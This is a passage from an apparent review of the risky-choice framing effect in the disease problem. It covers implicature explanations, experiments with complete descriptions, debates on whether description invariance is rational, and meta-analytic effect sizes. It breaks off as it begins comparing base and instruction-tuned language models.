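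In one of his 2014 experiments, Mandel tried to supply the missing information by adding "exactly" to the numbers. Simmons and Nelson (2013) report in *Exactly* that with the original text, 58% chose the sure option under gain wording and 26% under loss wording, compared with 59% and 43% with "exactly". The framing gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with only about 38 people reading each version, the fall was not statistically significant. Mandel also found a larger effect when the text said "at least" than when it gave the numbers alone.

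In another experiment in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, Yeo asked 147 people how they had understood the numbers. For incomplete descriptions, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly". Only the people who had read the numbers as minimums showed a framing effect. The story also affected how people read the numbers. When it explained the choice by a shortage of medical resources, most people took the number saved as a maximum.

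Later experiments went against the hypothesis. Simmons and Nelson repeated the "exactly" test with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri used "exactly" in a yearly classroom exercise. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure program under gain wording and 25% under loss wording. Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, gave 52 German-speaking students both versions of a similar problem, with other tasks in between. The problem was set in a war zone and attached "exactly" to both the numbers and the probabilities. The sure option drew 51.9% under gain wording and 34.6% under loss wording, a gap of 17 points. Mandel's gap was about the same size, but his groups were too small for it to be distinguished from zero.

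Mandel's question about interpretation also has a weakness, because people answered it right after choosing. Someone who had just taken the sure program might say "at least 200" to make the choice look sensible. In a 2022 experiment, Claus put other tasks between the choice and the question, and 79% of people then reported a precise reading. Those people showed a framing effect, and so did the people who reported other readings.

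Claus and Walch also tested two phrases that set a maximum, the German equivalents of "up to" and "at most". If readers care only about the possible numbers, both phrases should reverse the effect, since "at most 200 saved" is worse than "at most 400 die". Among 101 students, "at most" reversed it, with 42.3% choosing the sure option under gain wording and 55.8% under loss wording. "Up to" left it in the usual direction, at 59.2% and 44.9%. Yet students gave similar estimates of how many people would live or die whichever phrase they read. Claus and Walch suggest that "at most 200 will be saved" draws attention to the people who won't be saved, while "up to 200" keeps it on those who will. This supports an explanation based on good and bad news over one based on numerical limits.

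Still, people do sometimes read quantities as minimums. *When Half Is at Least 50%* (Mandel and Kelly, 2024) told 902 people about 1,000 civilians in danger and asked how many would survive or die. Those who read that half would probably survive expected 554 survivors on average, and those who read that half would probably die expected 465. The order reversed when the forecast called the outcome unlikely, with 424 survivors expected when half were unlikely to survive and 633 when half were unlikely to die. An "at least half" reading explains the reversal, because if at least half are unlikely to survive, fewer than half probably will. But these people were estimating a number from an uncertain forecast, not choosing between programs. Reading a number as a minimum can add to a framing effect, but the experiments with "exactly" indicate that the effect does not require it.

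### Eighteen ways to describe the options

A description can mention the good part of an outcome, the bad part or both. With two options, that makes nine combinations under gain wording and nine under loss wording, so there are 81 ways to pair a gain version with a loss version. Most researchers who varied the descriptions had tested a few combinations each. In *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, Dou and DeKay (2019) noted that a review of the subject covered only seven of the 81 pairings.

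DeKay and Dou tested all 18 combinations on 906 people recruited online and 521 students. The choices followed their valence scores closely, but a framing effect remained even between versions that mentioned the same parts. It also appeared with complete descriptions, although every account predicted no effect there. That comparison included only 97 people, and the sure option always came first on the page.

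In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. The sample closely matched census figures for gender, race, region and income, but had too few people over 60 and too few without a college education. DeKay randomly assigned each person to one of the 18 combinations. Each person then made four choices with that kind of description, about a disease threatening 3,000 people, a drought threatening 24,000 acres of crops, an investment of $15,000 and a wildfire threatening 7,200 animals. The sure option and the gamble always had the same average result, and their order on the page varied at random. Within each scenario, the amounts and probabilities were the same in every description.

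The table shows six of the 81 pairings, restated with the numbers from the original disease problem. Where a cell contains two phrases, the gain wording comes first. The predictions come from DeKay and Dou's valence scores.

| Sure option | Gamble | Predicted effect | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved / 400 die | Complete | 1 | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
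| Complete | Complete | 0 | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| 200 saved / 400 die | 1/3 chance 600 saved / 2/3 chance 600 die | 0 | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| 200 saved / 400 die | 2/3 chance none saved / 1/3 chance none die | 2 | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | Complete | −1 | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | 1/3 chance 600 saved / 2/3 chance 600 die | −2 | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

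The standard problem, in the top row, produced a gap of 23.7 points, less than half of the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found. A narrow majority still took the sure option under loss wording, so the majority preference did not reverse.

The rest of the table shows that the framing effect depends heavily on what the descriptions leave out. Mentioning only the gamble's zero outcome tripled the gap, and describing the sure option by a negation reversed it. Prospect theory has no obvious way to explain these changes, because it doesn't specify how people handle negations or what they infer from missing information.

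The variants with an incomplete gamble are poor tests of description invariance. A "2/3 chance that none are saved" leaves out the outcome that has the remaining 1/3 chance. A reader who doesn't assume that all 600 are saved in that case is considering a different gamble. Only the versions with two complete descriptions give readers all the outcomes and probabilities.

### The effect that remains with complete descriptions

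With complete descriptions, people read either that 200 would be saved and 400 would not be saved (gain wording) or that 400 would die and 200 would not die (loss wording) if they chose the sure option. The description of the gamble also gave both outcomes. People chose the gamble 25.0% of the time in the gain version and 34.9% in the loss version, a statistically significant difference (p < .001) based on 1,898 choices by 477 people. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios, and it appeared whichever option came first.

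Earlier experiments had typically found no effect with complete descriptions, but most had fewer than 100 people in that comparison. If the true difference is the 9.9 points that DeKay found, an experiment with 50 people reading each version and making one choice each would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. Most such experiments would therefore not produce a significant result even if the effect is real. The earlier studies also differed in other ways, since many took place outside the United States and one used videos of balls rolling down tracks.

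Kühberger also cites an experiment by Druckman in which the effect disappeared when the sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". This wording uses the vocabulary of both frames, so it is a single neutral condition rather than a pair of versions to compare. DeKay's complete descriptions used "saved" and "not saved" in one version and "die" and "not die" in the other, so the two versions stated the same facts in different words.

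The effect that remains with complete descriptions is a problem for all three explanations in their usual forms. Complete descriptions are equally mixed in valence, so the valence account predicts no difference. They specify every number, so nobody has a reason to read "at least" into them. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the comparisons cancel out. DeKay tested three versions of that theory, in which people prefer "none saved" to "some not saved", rank them equally, or prefer "some not saved". The last fitted the choices best, but none predicted an effect with complete descriptions.

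The effect also appeared with incomplete descriptions. Matching each gain combination with the loss combination that mentions the same parts gives nine pairs. The gap was positive in all nine, ranging from about 2 to 20 points, and statistically significant in seven.

### Giving negations less force

DeKay's solution builds on Kühberger and Tanner's intuition that "some people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no one will be saved". DeKay and Dou's model scored both −1. The rescaled model keeps the gamble's original scores but estimates from the data how far a negation in the sure option moves the score. The scaling factor, *f*, is the distance between the good and bad descriptions of the sure option, as a fraction of the original distance.

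The best estimate of *f* was 0.61. At that value, "400 people will not be saved" scores −0.23 and "200 people will not die" scores +0.23, while "200 people will be saved" stays at +1 and "400 people will die" at −1. A complete description scores the average of its two parts, so the complete sure option scores about +0.39 under gain wording and −0.39 under loss wording. The gamble scores 0 under both. The sure option therefore looks somewhat good in one version and somewhat bad in the other, even though both contain all the facts. The predicted effect is 1 − *f*, or 0.39 times the standard effect. The observed gap was 9.9 points, or 0.42 times the standard gap of 23.7.

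The rescaled model also fitted the full set of choices better than every version of fuzzy-trace theory and every other version of the valence account, after a penalty for its extra parameter. After accounting for the scores, loss wording still roughly doubled the odds of choosing the gamble in the original valence model, but its effect was close to zero in the rescaled model.

But DeKay had not preregistered this model and estimated *f* from the same choices the model was fitted to. A model with an adjustable factor is likely to fit the data used to set that factor. DeKay then applied the value of 0.61 to the two 2024 samples, where it again removed the leftover effect. This is useful evidence against a fluke, although those samples used nearly the same materials and had already shown the puzzle the model was meant to solve. *Framing Pragmatics* (2016) gives some independent support for grading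 words by strength, because the positive or negative force of the wording explained choices in the disease problem better than reference points did.

The rescaled model's good fit also does not prove that mild negations cause the remaining effect. Algebraically, the model gives the sure option's description less weight than the gamble's and adds a constant push towards the gamble under loss wording. A shift in the reference point might produce a similar push. One could test this by describing the sure option as "200 people will live and 400 will die" in both versions and framing only the gamble. The rescaled model predicts no effect there, because the sure option contains no negation and scores 0 both times. If the word "saved" or "die" in the gamble still moves the reference point, there should still be some effect.

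### How much incomplete wording explains

Completing the descriptions reduced the gap in DeKay's experiment from 23.7 points to 9.9. By that measure, incomplete wording accounts for about 14 points, or nearly 60% of the standard effect. The percentage is approximate because only 118 people faced the standard problem, but it is consistent with the earlier samples, in which the effect was about half as large when the descriptions were complete.

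Those 14 points may have more than one cause. Some readers may take 200 as a minimum, while others may respond to a description that contains only good news. The remaining 10 points are harder to attribute to the experimenter's omissions, since these readers were told every outcome.

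## Whether being moved by a frame is an error

DeKay's respondents read every outcome and probability, but the wording still shifted their choices by about ten points. Whether they made an error depends on whether a rational person must obey description invariance, which requires making the same choice however the same options are described.

### The case for invariance

Tversky and Kahneman identified four main assumptions behind expected utility theory and ranked them by how hard they are to reject. The easiest to reject is cancellation, the rule that people should ignore any event in which all their options have the same result. Next is transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They considered the other two, description invariance and dominance, essential. Dominance forbids choosing an option that is worse than another in some event and better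 in none.

By 1986, many theorists had given up cancellation because of the Allais paradox, and some had given up transitivity to allow for regret, weakening the theory of rational choice to fit what people do. Tversky and Kahneman argued that theorists could not give up invariance in the same way, because rewording the options without changing any outcome gives a person no reason to choose differently. A theory that allowed for framing effects would therefore no longer describe rational choice. They concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

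People who violate invariance can also end up worse off by their own standards, like those who chose a pair of gambles that was $10 worse than another at the same odds. A dishonest dealer could also exploit them with a version of the "money pump" that economists use to argue against intransitive preferences. Suppose the dealer describes a gamble and a sure option as gains, and a customer who holds the gamble pays $1 to exchange it for the sure option. The dealer then describes the same two options as losses, and the customer pays another $1 to get the gamble back, ending up with the original gamble and $2 less. Even without a dealer, whoever writes the description has some control over the choice. A patient's treatment might depend on whether a leaflet lists survivors or deaths.

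Tversky and Kahneman also argued that people follow the rules of rational choice when they can easily see how the rules apply. They compared framing to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make the shorter of two lines look longer. A rectangle drawn around the figure makes the true lengths obvious. Similarly, the people who discussed both versions of the disease problem with them wanted to be consistent. In 2000, Kahneman wrote that decision makers should consider both versions and judge for themselves whether the differences justify different choices. But McKenzie, Sher and colleagues point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) that Kahneman and Tversky gave only anecdotes about what people wished.

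### What a speaker's wording tells a listener

The best-supported reply is that logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other, as with "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die". *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) introduced a stricter standard, information equivalence, which requires that a listener learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of description. The survival and death rates may not meet this standard, because a doctor might be more likely to mention survival when a treatment saves more patients than usual.

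The argument is a short application of Bayes' rule. Let *C* be a fact that matters to the choice, such as the treatment being better than average, and suppose a speaker can use description A or description B. If speakers use A more often when *C* is true, so that

*P*(A | *C*) > *P*(A | not *C*)

then *C* is more probable after a listener hears A than after the listener hears B:

*P*(*C* | A) > *P*(*C* | B)

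In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which speakers chose their words this way. People rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white sides, and others had five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, so some people got results they didn't expect. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people with one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those with five. Three blacks is more than the first group would expect and fewer than the second would, so speakers tended to name the color that had come up more often than expected.

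A listener who thought the two dice equally likely could learn about the die from which color the speaker named. After hearing "black came up three times", the chance that the die had only one black side would be 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. After hearing "white came up three times", it would be 21%, assuming that everyone who didn't name black named white.

Listeners pick up such hints. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty cup, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty one and then place "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. The result was similar with quarters, and follow-up questionnaires indicated that people hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose.

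Wording can convey approval as well. In an experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people gave a research team more money after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie told people about either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate in both cases, and asked them to describe the team's record to a supervisor. Those who had read about the brilliant team were more likely to mention successes. Someone who hears about a team's successes therefore has some reason to think well of it.

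These experiments don't show that the hints cause framing effects. Leong and colleagues tested that link in experiments that McKenzie and colleagues describe. People valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of his shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group estimated how a typical player would do, and those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates. A third group read the complete record, 40% made and 60% missed, and an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", although their own description of him was neutral. In another experiment, basketball experts showed a much smaller effect for the player but the usual effect for a medical treatment. Presumably they already knew how well a typical player shoots and didn't need the hint.

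### Whether leakage covers the disease problem

In a framing experiment, the experimenter assigns the wording at random, so the wording carries no information about the treatment or the player. Participants usually don't know this, and it is reasonable for them to draw conclusions from the wording as they would in ordinary conversation, even though the evidence is misleading. It would not be reasonable for a patient to do so if they knew that the doctor had tossed a coin to choose between "survive" and "die".

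Random assignment therefore doesn't defeat the reply. The disease problem raises another difficulty because both programs get the same kind of wording, so describing them as lives saved would have to hint that the sure program is better than the gamble. To look for such a hint, Sher and McKenzie had people read complete descriptions of both programs, say which they preferred, and then fill in blanks to describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. For a listener who thought the two preferences equally common, hearing "saved" would raise the chance that the speaker favored the sure program from 50% to 63%, and hearing "die" would lower it to 27%.

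That is a real hint, but these speakers mostly described the gamble as a chance that 600 people would be saved and a chance that 600 would die. The standard problem uses only "saved" or only "die" for both programs, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established what readers can infer from that choice. Even a clear hint might not be worth following. A doctor probably knows more than a patient about typical survival rates, but the disease problem gives readers exact estimates for both programs. The hint may then show only that the speaker prefers safety, a preference the reader has no particular reason to share.

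Leakage is also a poor defense for someone who sees both versions side by side and knows they describe the same programs, because that person has the same evidence for both answers. Yet people who answer inconsistently often see nothing wrong with it. Frisch (1993) asked people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did.

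McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. Under gain wording, 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% under loss wording, and about 20% of individuals showed a framing effect. The researchers then showed the versions together, explained that only the wording differed, and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. People who had shown the effect averaged 1.3, and the rest averaged 0.1. Reading arguments for and against invariance hardly changed these ratings. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question. In a similar experiment with beef described as "85% lean" or "15% fat", 45% of people rated it differently under the two descriptions, and only 15% of participants revised a rating after seeing them together.

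This evidence weakens the claim that people who violate invariance wish they didn't. It is weaker evidence that they are right to violate it, since people who have just given two answers have a motive to defend them. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that such results may depend on their wording of the arguments, and they cite a study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that used another approach and got rather different results.

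### Choices without a settled preference

A framing effect proves that someone chose badly only if one of the options is better by that person's own standards. Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, which means that given any two options, a person prefers one, prefers the other or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference is rare, because the slightest improvement to either option would end it. But McKenzie and colleagues argue that people often have no preference at all, because their values are too imprecise to rank the options.

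Suppose a shopper cares between two and three times as much about one quality of a product as about another. One product scores 5 on both qualities, and a rival scores 4 on the more important quality and 6 on the other. If *w* is the weight of the more important quality, the first product leads by

(5*w* + 5) − (4*w* + 6) = *w* − 1

which is positive for every weight from 2 to 3. If the rival's second score rises to 7.5, the lead becomes *w* − 2.5, which is negative at 2 and positive at 3. The shopper's values no longer determine which product is better.

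In the disease problem, someone could be undecided between guaranteeing 200 survivors and giving all 600 people a chance of survival. If that person chooses the sure program when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths, neither choice goes against their values. This defense applies regardless of who chose the wording, and it still holds when one person sees both versions.

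However, it permits a framing effect without explaining why "saved" should favor the sure program, and it doesn't help anyone with a firm view about gambling with lives. Choices that are harmless separately can also do harm together, as McKenzie and colleagues concede about the dominated pair of gambles. They suggest that people often protect themselves by sticking to an arbitrary first choice when a related problem comes up. A customer who did that would refuse the dealer's second trade.

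### Knowingly valuing one outcome in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that a rational person can value an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that it is the same outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis or fail his fleet. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter, so whether he prefers the killing to failing his fleet depends on how the killing is described. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. As Kühberger explains the argument, each description gives Agamemnon different reasons for acting.

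Critics object that Agamemnon can't confine each preference to its own description, because he knows that both descriptions refer to one killing. Bermúdez holds that people facing complex decisions respond, partly through their emotions, to outcomes under some description, and that no neutral version of the problem captures what they are choosing between. This explains why Agamemnon is torn, but he can act only once, and his two preferences require opposite acts.

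Another objection is that Agamemnon's preferences don't conflict with invariance. He would rather obey Artemis and would rather not kill his daughter, but each preference holds only when other things are equal. Here they aren't, and he hasn't yet formed an overall preference. Alternatively, if the way he understands his act is part of what he is choosing, the descriptions identify different options, and invariance doesn't require him to treat them alike. On either reading, we can call him rational without giving up invariance.

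Bermúdez limits his defense of framing effects to problems of self-control, fairness and cooperation. He accepts that people are irrational if they learn that the "saved" and "die" versions of the disease problem are equivalent and still don't adjust their preferences. Kühberger doubts that this defense would work for simple equivalent wordings, since it is hard to justify different attitudes to a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure. McKenzie and colleagues are more lenient about the disease problem. In their view, a person who knows that the versions are equivalent may still have two reasonable goals, saving some people for certain and giving everyone a chance, and no settled way to rank them.

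### Useful habits and wrong answers

Kühberger concludes that framing effects show adaptive processes rather than human irrationality. People expect speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, so they look for a reason behind the choice of words. They may do the same in an experiment, even though the experimenter had no such reason.

McKenzie and colleagues use the psychologist David Funder's distinction between errors, which break a rule in a laboratory task, and mistakes, which have real consequences in ordinary life. Visual illusions illustrate the difference. People see two identical tabletops drawn at different angles as having different shapes because they interpret the flat drawing as a scene with depth. One patient, who was blind from age 3 until surgery 40 years later, doesn't see this illusion but has difficulty perceiving depth in real scenes. Tversky and Kahneman's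 comparison of framing effects with visual illusions can therefore support either side.

However, a habit that usually helps can still produce a wrong answer, and inferences about what a speaker means don't explain all the evidence in Kühberger's review. Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one or seven food pellets, then let them choose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. The birds' choices depended on what they had learned to expect, a pattern like the human framing effect. The birds were given no verbal description of the options, so a shift in reference point can apparently change choices without any inference about a speaker. Kühberger's conclusion would be more convincing with evidence that people who follow the wording of risky choices end up better off.

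### What it means to overcome a frame

Talking about overcoming a framing effect makes sense only when the effect is a fault. It is a fault when someone has the same evidence under both wordings and a settled view of which option is better, because at least one of their choices must then go against that view. It is also a fault when a person's choices combine into a dominated result, even if they had no settled view beforehand.

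A listener is right to be moved by a frame when the speaker chose the wording, the speaker may know something relevant that the listener doesn't, and the listener gives the hint in that wording no more weight than it deserves. Sher and McKenzie show that the information leaked by a speaker's choice of frame justifies the direction of many framing effects, but a listener could still overreact to a weak hint.

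Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people would satisfy invariance if they converted every description to a standard form, such as survival rates, before judging it. A patient with a printed table comparing all the treatments would lose nothing by doing this, but a patient who hears "85% survive" from a doctor, and doesn't know what is usual, would lose the hint in the doctor's wording. A language model could become consistent in the same way, but it would also lose such hints, whether or not models should answer as people do.

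An experimenter can remove the hint by telling respondents the typical survival rate or that the wording was chosen by coin flip. If the effect disappears, it probably came from an inference about the speaker. If it remains, the experimenter still has to find out whether respondents have a settled preference, because the percentages choosing each option don't show whether people chose against their own view or had no view. One way to find out is to show respondents both versions, ask whether they consider either option better, and compare the answer with their earlier choices.

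## How large the effect is in people and what reduces it

In recent experiments with the disease problem, the sure program has usually been 25 to 30 percentage points more popular under gain wording than under loss wording, a little over half the 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981. Psychologists have tried many ways to reduce the effect, with modest success.

### From effect sizes to percentage points

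Some framing experiments record choices and others record ratings, so researchers who pool them need a common scale. Most use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

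Rachev and colleagues convert a choice between two programs to *d* using the odds of choosing the sure option, which are the share who choose it divided by the share who don't. They divide the odds under gain wording by the odds under loss wording to get an odds ratio, then multiply its natural logarithm by 0.55. A *d* of 0.60 therefore corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3. If the percentages choosing the sure option under the two wordings are equally far from 50%, they are about 63% for gain wording and 37% for loss wording, a framing gap of 26 or 27 points. Kühberger converts *d* through a correlation coefficient instead and gets 64% and 36%, so the choice of method matters little here.

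Cohen's *h* compares two percentages directly. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the proportions choosing the sure option under each wording, it is:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The formula gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%, where a percentage has less room to change. The original disease problem, with 72% and 22%, has an *h* of 1.05. An *h* of 0.61 centered on 50% corresponds to 65% against 35%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

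### Large samples and publication bias

Kühberger's first meta-analysis, from 1998, pooled more than 200 effect sizes from about 30,000 people and found an average *d* of 0.31. The tasks varied widely, and some were very different from the disease problem. A year later, Kühberger and two colleagues pooled more than 40 studies that resembled the disease problem more closely. In those studies, 63% of participants chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording.

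Averages like these are too high if journals tend to reject experiments that find no effect. In 2018, Steiger and Kühberger therefore reanalyzed the older data with p-curve, a method that estimates an effect from the pattern of the statistically significant results alone. The estimate rose to 0.52. Kühberger takes the increase to mean that framing research has no publication bias. But the estimate may have risen partly because p-curve gives little weight to types of task with weak effects, which produce few significant results. The effect varied from 0.16 to 0.91 between types of task.

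A better safeguard is to run one experiment in many places and count every result. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, did this for 13 psychological effects in the Many Labs project. They gave the disease problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from elsewhere. Every sample followed the same procedure, and the researchers wrote their analysis plan beforehand. Two of the 13 effects failed to replicate, but framing did replicate, with a *d* of 0.60. The framing effect also varied little between laboratory and online samples or between American and foreign ones.

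The largest samples come from an online survey about the COVID-19 pandemic in spring 2020. Im and Chen, whose analysis Kühberger cites, analyzed more than 100,000 respondents from 49 countries and calculated *h* = 0.61. Rachev and colleagues analyzed 88,181 respondents to the same survey, from 47 countries, and reported *d* = 0.69. Both numbers correspond to a gap of about 30 points, so they are the same result in different units, not independent confirmations.

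| Evidence | People or studies | Reported result | Framing gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem, 1981 | 307 people | 72% and 22% | 50 |
| Meta-analysis of many framing tasks, 1998 | About 30,000 people | *d* = 0.31 | About 14 |
| Meta-analysis of disease-type problems, 1999 | Over 40 studies | 63% and 41% | 22 |
| Many Labs, 2014 | 6,344 people | *d* = 0.60 | About 27 |
| Reanalysis with p-curve, 2018 | Studies from the 1998 analysis | *d* = 0.52 | About 23 |
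| Pandemic survey, 2020 | 88,181 people | *d* = 0.69 | About 30 |

The survey respondents were volunteers recruited through social media, and nearly three quarters were women. They also answered the question, which describes a deadly outbreak, during a real outbreak. Rachev and colleagues had predicted that stress would enlarge the effect, and it was larger than in Many Labs. Within the survey, however, people with a stress score one standard deviation above average showed an effect only a few percent larger, so individual stress can explain little of the difference. The effect also varied between countries. Many Labs had not detected such variation, but most of its samples had only 80 to 200 people, too few to reveal modest differences between places.

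The effect depends little on the details of the problem. In a 2022 experiment that Kühberger describes, DeKay and colleagues varied the subject (human lives, animals, crops or money), the size of the stakes, the probabilities, the order of the options and the layout of the page. The gap averaged about 26 points and persisted through almost all of these changes. This is hard to reconcile with the 1992 version of prospect theory, whose decision weights imply that the usual pattern should not hold at extreme probabilities. The 1999 meta-analysis also found no reversal at low probabilities.

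Chance alone is a poor explanation for the larger gap in 1981. About 150 people read each version, so the margin of error was roughly 10 points either way, and even the low end of that range puts the gap well above 30 points. But the disease problem became famous because its result was so striking, and results that attract attention for being large tend to be overestimates.

Later results might also be weaker because some participants now recognize the problem. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, tested this with about 250 workers who were new to Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Only 2% said they had seen the problem before. The gap was 31 points, so familiarity cannot account for most of the decline since 1981.

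### Survival rates, beef and moral judgments

The best-known medical example is the lung cancer experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982), in which physicians, patients and business students chose radiation over surgery more often when they read mortality figures than survival figures. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1986 that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or students trained in statistics than among clinic patients.

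Peng, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, gave a similar problem to male Chinese undergraduates, with about 50 reading each version. In the problem, half of the surgical patients died during the operation, but 40 of every 100 were alive after five years, compared with no deaths during radiation and only 20 alive after five years. On a scale from 1 (surely radiation) to 6 (surely surgery), the average was 3.22 with survival figures and 2.68 with mortality figures, a *d* of 0.42. The direction matches the original, but the groups were small and the result was only just statistically significant.

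Other students in the experiment rated a single drug. Those who read that 70 of 100 patients got better rated it 4.36 out of 6 on average, and those who read that 30 didn't get better rated it 3.26. This effect (*d* = 0.64) was larger than the one for a version of the disease problem set in a hospital (*d* = 0.52), but the groups were so small that the difference means little.

Food labels have a similar effect on ratings. Kühberger summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis by Dolgopolova and colleagues, which covered 25 studies of framing and food. Positive wording improved attitudes to the food a good deal (*d* = 0.82) but barely affected what people intended to do (*d* = 0.05). Direct experience also weakens the effect. In Levin and Gaeth's original beef experiment (1988), the advantage of "75% lean" over "25% fat" shrank once people tasted the meat, which gave them better evidence than the label.

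Wording also affects judgments of right and wrong. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 people and found a *d* of 0.50 when different people read the two versions. The published studies showed signs of publication bias, so the true average is probably lower.

### Reflection, numeracy and expertise

Some experiments suggest that hasty thinking contributes to framing effects. Kühberger cites studies in which the effect grew under time pressure and one, by Almashat and colleagues, in which it shrank when people had to deliberate. People's general habits of thought are much less informative. Questionnaires about how much people enjoy thinking, trust their intuition or consider opposing views have shown no consistent relationship with framing. Skill with numbers and personality also make little difference.

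These findings are compatible, because a person who generally enjoys hard problems may still answer a short questionnaire quickly. Prompting people to think when they choose may therefore reduce the framing effect more than selecting thoughtful people does. But the evidence that deliberation helps comes from much smaller experiments than the evidence that the effect exists.

Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Online panels in social science research*, gave the disease problem to 446 Mechanical Turk workers and 534 people from commercial survey panels, all of whom had passed a short vocabulary test. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. The Mechanical Turk workers got about one more question right on average, scoring like students at top universities. Yet their framing gap was 33 points, compared with 27 for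 the panel members, and the difference was not statistically significant.

That comparison has a flaw, because 79% of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the reflection test before and some may have remembered the answers. Still, it does not support the idea that people who do well on such tests resist framing.

Inattention does not explain the effect well either. Another 248 panel members failed the vocabulary test and also did much worse on questions that checked whether they were reading. Their gap was 23 points, slightly smaller than the gap among those who passed, as one would expect if some answered at random.

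The framing effect seems slightly smaller in younger adults. Best and Charness pooled 18 studies with more than 3,000 people and found that younger adults gambled more than older adults under gain wording, with no age difference under loss wording. According to Rachev and colleagues, good moods have eliminated the effect in some studies and enlarged it in another.

Expertise sometimes reduces the effect, as it did for the basketball experts described earlier. Medical training did not protect physicians from the effect of wording in the lung cancer experiment, where the problem already supplied the survival figures. Expertise probably helps most when it gives people information that others would infer from the wording.

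### Having seen the problem before

Experimental results conflict on whether people who know the disease problem are less affected by its framing. In the pandemic survey, the effect was roughly a fifth smaller among the 8% of respondents who said they recognized the problem than among those who said they didn't. It was also smaller among those who weren't sure.

Chandler and colleagues found no such difference. About a quarter of their Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem, but leaving those workers out changed the gap by only a tenth of a point. Robinson and colleagues got a similar result when they compared their newcomers with a standard sample of workers, 32% of whom had seen the problem.

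| Mechanical Turk sample | Had seen the problem | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.3% | 77.2% | 48.1% | 29.1 |
| Newcomers | 2.3% | 60.9% | 29.5% | 31.4 |

The standard sample was more cautious under both wordings, but the gaps were almost the same.

The smaller experiments are consistent with the survey. Chandler and colleagues' margin of error ran from a halving of the odds ratio to a near doubling, and the survey's reduction of about 24% falls well inside that range. Familiarity probably goes with a slightly smaller effect, which only a very large sample can detect. Familiarity may not be the cause, since people who recognize a famous psychology problem probably differ from others in education and interests.

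### Changing what people read

Giving people more information has been a better way to reduce the framing effect than looking for people who resist it. In DeKay and Dou's experiments, complete descriptions of the options roughly halved the effect.

Showing the same person both versions also seems to reduce the effect. McKenzie and colleagues, and Claus and Walch, did this and found gaps of only 16 or 17 points, compared with the usual 25 to 30. The comparison is rough, because both teams altered the problem and Claus and Walch tested only 52 people. People who see the second version may recognize the problem and repeat their first answer to be consistent, without deciding which program is better.

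With the usual gap of 26 points, up to 74% of people might make the same choice under both wordings. Only about 20% of the individuals whom McKenzie and colleagues checked showed a framing effect, so many people are consistent, at least when they see both versions. Outside an experiment, a patient or voter often hears only one version, and no trait that psychologists have measured reliably identifies who would have chosen the same way after hearing the other.

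## What instruction tuning changes: base and tuned models compared

People who resist a frame differ from other people in many ways at once, so psychologists can rarely tell which difference matters. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because developers make each instruction-tuned model from a particular base model. If they release both, a researcher can ask both the same questions and attribute a difference in the answers to the tuning.

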